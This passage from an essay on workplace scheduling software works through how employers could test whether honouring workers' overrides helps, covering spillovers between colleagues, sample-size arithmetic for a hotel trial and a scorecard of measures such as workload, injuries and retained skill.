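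For scheduling, the test's most important limitation is that it works only when the judgment doesn't affect the result. An attendant who says a room will take an hour may then work at a pace that fills the hour, which would look like foresight in the test. In the hospital study, a different specialist usually decided on the later treatment, which reduced the problem. A hotel could have one attendant estimate the time and another clean the room. But it can't use the test to judge decisions about which rooms to clean first, because changing the order is supposed to change how long guests wait.

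### When one worker's override affects another

All these comparisons become unreliable if one worker's override changes a colleague's results. Suppose Ana and Bea share one service elevator, and both ask to change floors early. The hotel honors Ana's request and blocks Bea's. Ana gets the elevator first and saves 10 minutes, which makes Bea wait 10 minutes longer. Comparing the two suggests that honoring an override saves 20 minutes, but the hotel has saved no time overall.

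Zalando faced a similar problem, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy another. The company grouped products so that each group had few substitutes outside it, then blocked or allowed changes for a whole group at a time. Spillovers can also pass through the software. In the larger experiment, blocking managers' discounts was followed by a very small fall in prices across the range. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was compensating for the higher prices on products whose discounts were blocked. A task scheduler may likewise rearrange everyone's work when it blocks one person's change.

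Employers can reduce spillovers by randomizing larger units. A hotel could allow overrides for everyone on randomly chosen days and for nobody on the rest. If delays on one day carry over to the next, it could switch weekly instead and ignore the first day after each change. A ride-hailing company would need to randomize by city or by period, because a trip that one driver refuses goes to another. A chain with many similar hotels could randomize whole sites, which would also measure slower effects such as resignations.

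### How many overrides does a test need?

Suppose a hotel wants to detect an average saving of five minutes of guest waiting per override. Waiting times vary a lot for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of overrides needed in each group is then about

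*n* = 15.7 × (30 / 5)² = 565.

The hotel therefore needs about 1,130 proposed overrides, half honored and half blocked. If its attendants propose 40 a day, the test takes about four weeks. To detect a saving of 2.5 minutes, the hotel would need four times as many overrides.

To disturb workers less, the hotel could block only a fifth of the proposals. The test would then need about 1,770 proposals and take a little over six weeks, but the hotel would block about 350 proposals instead of 565.

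Randomizing whole days takes longer because overrides on the same day share the same weather, guests and staff. If differences between days account for 5% of the variation, the hotel has to multiply the sample by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95, which brings it to about 3,330 overrides, or 84 days. That is still practical for one hotel, but comparing veterans with newcomers would take most of a year. Detecting a five-minute difference between the savings of two equally large groups takes about four times as many overrides as detecting a five-minute saving overall.

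Injuries are rarer still. If a hotel with 40 attendants expects two injuries a year, a drop to one is almost no evidence of improvement. A chain would have to combine data from many hotels over several years, and in the meantime watch for earlier signs such as reported pain or heavier workloads.

### A scorecard for deference

The following scorecard synthesizes the evidence on overrides, and no employer is known to use it in this form. A missed deferral is a decision the software made itself when the worker would have done better. A needless deferral is a decision the software left to the worker when its own choice would have been at least as good.

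| Measure | How to find out | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per override | Honor or block safe overrides at random | Comparing difficult days with easy ones |
| Missed deferrals | Let workers decide a random sample of the software's cases | Workers may be out of practice |
| Needless deferrals | Let the software decide a random sample of workers' cases | The sample must leave out safety decisions |
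| Results by experience | Compare the gain for newcomers and veterans | Veterans may get harder work |
| Results by task type | Compare the gain for, say, checkouts and staying guests | Some types will show a gain by luck |
| Workload | Time worked, distance walked and heavy tasks per person | Hidden hours and unrecorded help |
| Injuries | Injury and pain reports, pooled across sites | Workers may fear reporting |
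| Breaks | Breaks taken, checked by anonymous survey | Workers may log a break and keep working |
| Effects on colleagues | Totals for the whole shift, and who got the extra work | Looking only at the person who overrode |
| Retained skill | Have workers plan some shifts without the software each year | Only the keenest may volunteer |

Employers already collect some of these numbers for another purpose. Amazon, for example, tracks task times and idle time, a practice that the Senate's health and labor committee (HELP) investigated. Such records can show whether a new schedule leaves workers less time to recover. But if managers also use them for discipline, workers have a reason to distort them, and the records will make conditions look better than they are.

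The hotel should look at the measures together, because a gain in one can come from a loss in another. Suppose each honored override saves guests eight minutes but gives a colleague ten more minutes of work. The first row shows a success, but the row on colleagues shows that the hotel has moved the burden from guests to staff, which it may or may not be willing to do. A single combined score would hide that choice.

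It also helps to decide before the trial what each result would change, because otherwise each side can pick the results that suit it afterward. With ten measures and several types of task, at least one result will probably look good or bad by chance. A hotel and its union could agree, for example, that attendants will keep control of the order if guests wait no more than two minutes longer on average and workloads don't rise.

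An evaluation of deferring should count retained skill, even though it brings no immediate gain. If attendants lose the ability to plan a floor well, their overrides will get worse, and blocking those overrides will soon appear harmless. A hotel that tested overrides only after three years of enforcing the schedule could then wrongly conclude that its attendants' judgment had never been useful.
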